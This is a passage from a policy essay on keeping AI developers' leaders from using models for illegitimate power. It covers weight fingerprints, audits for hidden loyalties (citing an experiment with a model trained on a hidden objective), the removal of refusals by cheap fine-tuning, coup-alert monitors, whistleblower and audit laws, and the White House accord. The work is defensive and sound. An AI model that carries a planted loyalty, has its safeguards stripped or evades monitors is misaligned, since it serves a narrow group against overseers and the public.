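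Forethought proposes a similar check for the weights. The developer would take a fingerprint of the model straight after training, keep it in several safe places and regularly confirm that the model still matches it. This would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty planted during training, because the original fingerprint would already include it. Legitimate updates also change the weights, so several people would have to approve a new fingerprint for each one.

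### Audits that reach the top

Auditors who are investigating a company's leaders need rights that the leaders can't withdraw, because they can't rely on the leaders for help the way they could when looking for an engineer's private project.

Audit coverage matters most for compute. Suppose an executive may exempt 5% of a 100,000-chip cluster from the audit for confidential work. He would then have 5,000 unaudited chips, five times the diversion in the earlier example, and the auditors would find nothing wrong with the other 95%. Auditors therefore have to account for every chip-hour at the site, even if only one cleared auditor sees what some of the jobs did.

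Forethought recommends that auditors looking for a hidden loyalty have access to the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic supports this. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but an audit limited to questioning the model is probably weak.

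The auditor also needs to be independent. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Congress responded in 2002 by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. An AI developer could give a similar committee that responsibility and appoint the auditor for a fixed term, so that nobody can dismiss the auditor for asking about the chief executive's project.

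No agreed method exists yet for such audits. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among security priorities. They ranked specifications for the best security red-teaming (simulated attacks) second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which employs three of the survey's authors, sells both auditing and red-teaming. Forethought wants a red team to try, under realistic conditions, to obtain an unrestricted model or plant a loyalty in a model. That test would be most informative if the red team had the chief executive's permissions.

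### Rules on unrestricted models

Forethought suggests that developers offer models without safety filters only through a service that logs every request, require several people's permission to use them, or avoid training them at all. A strict rule would prevent anyone, whatever their rank, from using such a model alone.

Fine-tuning makes this hard to enforce. Researchers fine-tune models constantly, and removing a model's refusals may take only a few hours of chip time, as in the earlier $1,250 example. A leader who can't get permission to use the official unrestricted version could ask one trusted researcher to make another.

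Developers can also train the ordinary model to refuse. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructed the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Forethought proposes adding that models should not help executives escape oversight by their board or shareholders. An executive could order a new version without such a rule, but would need the cooperation of whoever trains it, and perhaps of the models that do much of the training work.

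Refusals also hinder honest research. A request to plant a secret loyalty looks the same whether it comes from a plotter or from someone testing whether auditors would detect the loyalty. Forethought suggests allowing such work but logging it and comparing it with the person's official duties, or requiring several sign-offs, with more for projects that use more compute.

It also proposes that models alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's monitors handle 50 to 100 million records of AI activity a week, so even one false alarm per million would mean 50 to 100 false accusations a week. To investigate that many, outsiders would need detailed alerts, which might include trade secrets.

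Someone also has to interpret the rules. If a model follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, they gain power because only they know what they intended. If it follows a committee's reading, the committee could misuse its power to interpret. If the model decides for itself, a user may persuade it to accept a loophole. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this and recommends testing models on as many strange cases as possible beforehand.

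### Giving several parties the same abilities

Logs and audits may reveal how a leader uses an exceptional model, but other people may still be unable to resist that leader. Forethought therefore proposes giving the project's board, auditors, legislators from several parties and many of the project's employees the same level of access to the model as the chief executive or head of state.

Forethought proposes sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. It would make help with strategy and persuasion public where possible, because broad access does little harm and prevents one side from having it alone. Hacking abilities would go first to defenders, as they did with Mythos. Employees and auditors would both have access to the best models for AI research. Weapons development abilities would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee them. If nobody is supposed to use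 a dangerous ability, the restriction has to be impossible to bypass, or one person who gets around it may have exclusive access.

Giving an auditor the same model as a leader helps little unless the auditor also has comparable compute. Under the earlier assumptions, a leader with 1,000 chips could run 10,000 agents, while an auditor with one eight-chip server could run 80. A leader could also give the auditor an older model and claim it is the latest. The auditor could detect the substitution by comparing the models' fingerprints if they could inspect the machines the leader uses.

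### How far developers and governments have adopted the proposals

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* made these proposals to both developers and governments. Several of the measures now exist in some form, though usually for other reasons, and most lack the features that would bind a leader.

| Safeguard | Adoption so far | Weakness against a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Training models not to help with a seizure of power | Anthropic has published such a rule for Claude | The company can change the rule or train another version |
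| Giving hacking abilities to defenders first | Anthropic did so with Mythos | Anthropic alone chose the recipients |
| Several people's approval for sensitive access | Anthropic requires a second person for access to weights | No public evidence that senior executives can't waive it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California has it, and Illinois will from 2028 | The protected subjects are narrow |
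| Independent audits | Illinois will require them from 2028, and six companies have promised them | They check the company's own safety plan or controls |
| Full-access audits for secret loyalties | Researchers have tested related methods | Neither state's law specifically requires them |
| Contracts that let a developer veto some government uses | Anthropic kept two limits, and the Pentagon penalised it | NSPM-11 now pushes agencies to rule out such vetoes |
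| Equal access for auditors and legislators of all parties | No public evidence of adoption | |

Forethought also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests sending orders through several officers or requiring several approvals, possibly with a court veto. No armed force is publicly known to have adopted such a rule for AI.

### Whistleblower and audit laws

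California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a superior if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent such reports. Contracts had been an obstacle at OpenAI, which until May 2024 asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

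Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it, an exception clearly written with dishonest leaders in mind.

The subjects the law covers are much less suited to them. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chief executive who used a model to collect damaging facts about his directors would fall far outside this definition. Even one who used it to plan a coup might fall outside it, because he would be supervising the model. Theft of weights counts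 as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

An employee may have more success reporting a breach of the Act, the other ground for a report. Delaney and colleagues note that developers must follow the plans they publish. If a developer's plan required two independent approvals for every use of an unrestricted model, including use by executives, a chief executive who skipped them would put the company in breach. However, the law doesn't require developers to include such a rule in their plans.

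Illinois used the same template for SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), it applies most heavily to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors each year to check their compliance with it. The framework must cover internal governance, risks from internal use, and the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

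That wording plainly covers an engineer who steals weights. It is less clear whether it covers a chief executive, because the company's rules may authorise a transfer he approves. The auditors would check those rules too, but mainly to see whether the company follows them.

National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the company will publish a redacted summary of each audit and send the full version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Large developers must also set up anonymous reporting channels, and may not retaliate. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million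 penalty is 0.6% of that revenue, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet's objection is reasonable for judgments such as whether a risk is acceptable. It would apply less to counts of the people who can access the model weights or the security exceptions executives granted themselves, if the law required those counts.

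The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses insiders more directly. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "protect against insider threats", including sabotage or theft by the models themselves. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. As an outside body, the office could use this information to ask who can override the measures, but the quoted passages do not require it to investigate executives.

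### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work alongside staff every day could notice things an annual auditor would miss, such as a team whose purpose nobody will discuss. But the essay was about the pace of AI development, and evaluators who are there to measure a model's abilities have no particular reason to ask what executives do with it. Both commitments are also voluntary promises by chief executives. To restrain either man, the evaluators would need contracts he can't end, the right to choose what they examine, and permission to report outside the company without his approval.

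Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

- The company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
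- An internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive the reports.

On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committees to meet by then.

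The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that contains many of the accord's principles.

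The accord's commitments concern models that misbehave. If an executive tells a model to search for damaging facts about a director, and it does, the model has done what its user intended, and the auditor could truthfully report that every control was working. The board committee is the part of the accord most likely to be useful against a chief executive, because its members could decide to examine his use of the models too. But the committee's independence varies between companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

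None of these laws and promises specifically requires anyone to examine how a developer's leaders use its models and compute for purposes those leaders authorised themselves. Several could require this with small additions. A state could make developers include executives in their access counts and report every exception, and the accord's signatories could ask their auditors to do the same.

### Secrecy and the number of witnesses

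Security advisers want fewer people to have access because any of them might steal, but any of them might also notice and report capture. For illustration, suppose each person with access to the weights has the usual 0.1% yearly chance of being willing to steal them, and each person who can see how the model is used has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting capture.

| Arrangement | Can reach the weights | Can see how the model is used | Yearly chance of at least one willing thief | Chance that capture stays hidden |
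|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 | 20 | 2% | 82% |
| Open | 500 | 500 | 39% | 0.7% |
| Split | 20 | 500 | 2% | 0.7% |

The split arrangement seems to avoid the conflict by restricting access to the weights to a few people while letting many know who uses the model, for what purpose and with how much compute. Forethought similarly supports strong security for the weights and sharing information about their use with employees, auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties.

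The 0.7% is too optimistic because the 500 readers are not independent witnesses. If they all read the same summary and the chief executive can falsify it, none of them will notice anything. If he has a 20% chance of falsifying it successfully, capture stays hidden at least 20% of the time, however many people read it. Employees also have common reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting the value of their shares. Splitting access therefore works only if the readers include people outside the company and some of the readers can check the summary against the logs.

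Usage records can themselves be worth stealing, because a full record of what researchers ask a model would reveal training methods. Linwei Ding's documents showed how easily secrets in readable form can leave a company. Most of the 500 people could work from just the user's name, the model version, the stated purpose, the amount of compute and the approvals. A panel of perhaps 20 could read samples of the actual requests. If a tenth of an executive's requests were improper, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

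Reviewing the largest jobs need not cost much. Assigning two reviewers to each of the 200 largest jobs every month, for four hours each, would take 1,600 hours a month, or ten full-time staff. At $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, about 0.15% of the annual cost of renting a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 per chip-hour. It may be harder to find ten people who understand the research and don't want to do it themselves.

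A stronger objection is that waiting for approval slows work. A one-day wait adds less than 2% to a two-month training run, but an engineer whose run fails at 3 a.m. can't wait a day to restart it. Delays therefore suit rare decisions, such as making an unrestricted model or sending weights to a new site. In an emergency, one person could act at once if the system automatically notified the outside holders and the permission expired the next day. A leader could still declare emergencies repeatedly, but the outside holders would see how often it happened.

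Governments have further reasons for secrecy and more power to impose it. After an executive order in June 2026, the American government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such models. Publishing the rules of a review would reveal far less than publishing its results. Delaney and colleagues propose putting details of insider controls in a confidential annex for regulators. This is a sensible way to keep the details from thieves, but it makes those regulators almost the only outsiders who can see them. Sending the annex to two bodies that answer to different people would reduce the risk of relying on so few outsiders.

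Witnesses also need the means to act on what they learn. In July 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about a secret programme to monitor Americans' international communications without warrants. The rules prevented him from consulting his staff or outside experts. He told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not properly evaluate the programme, and he kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005.
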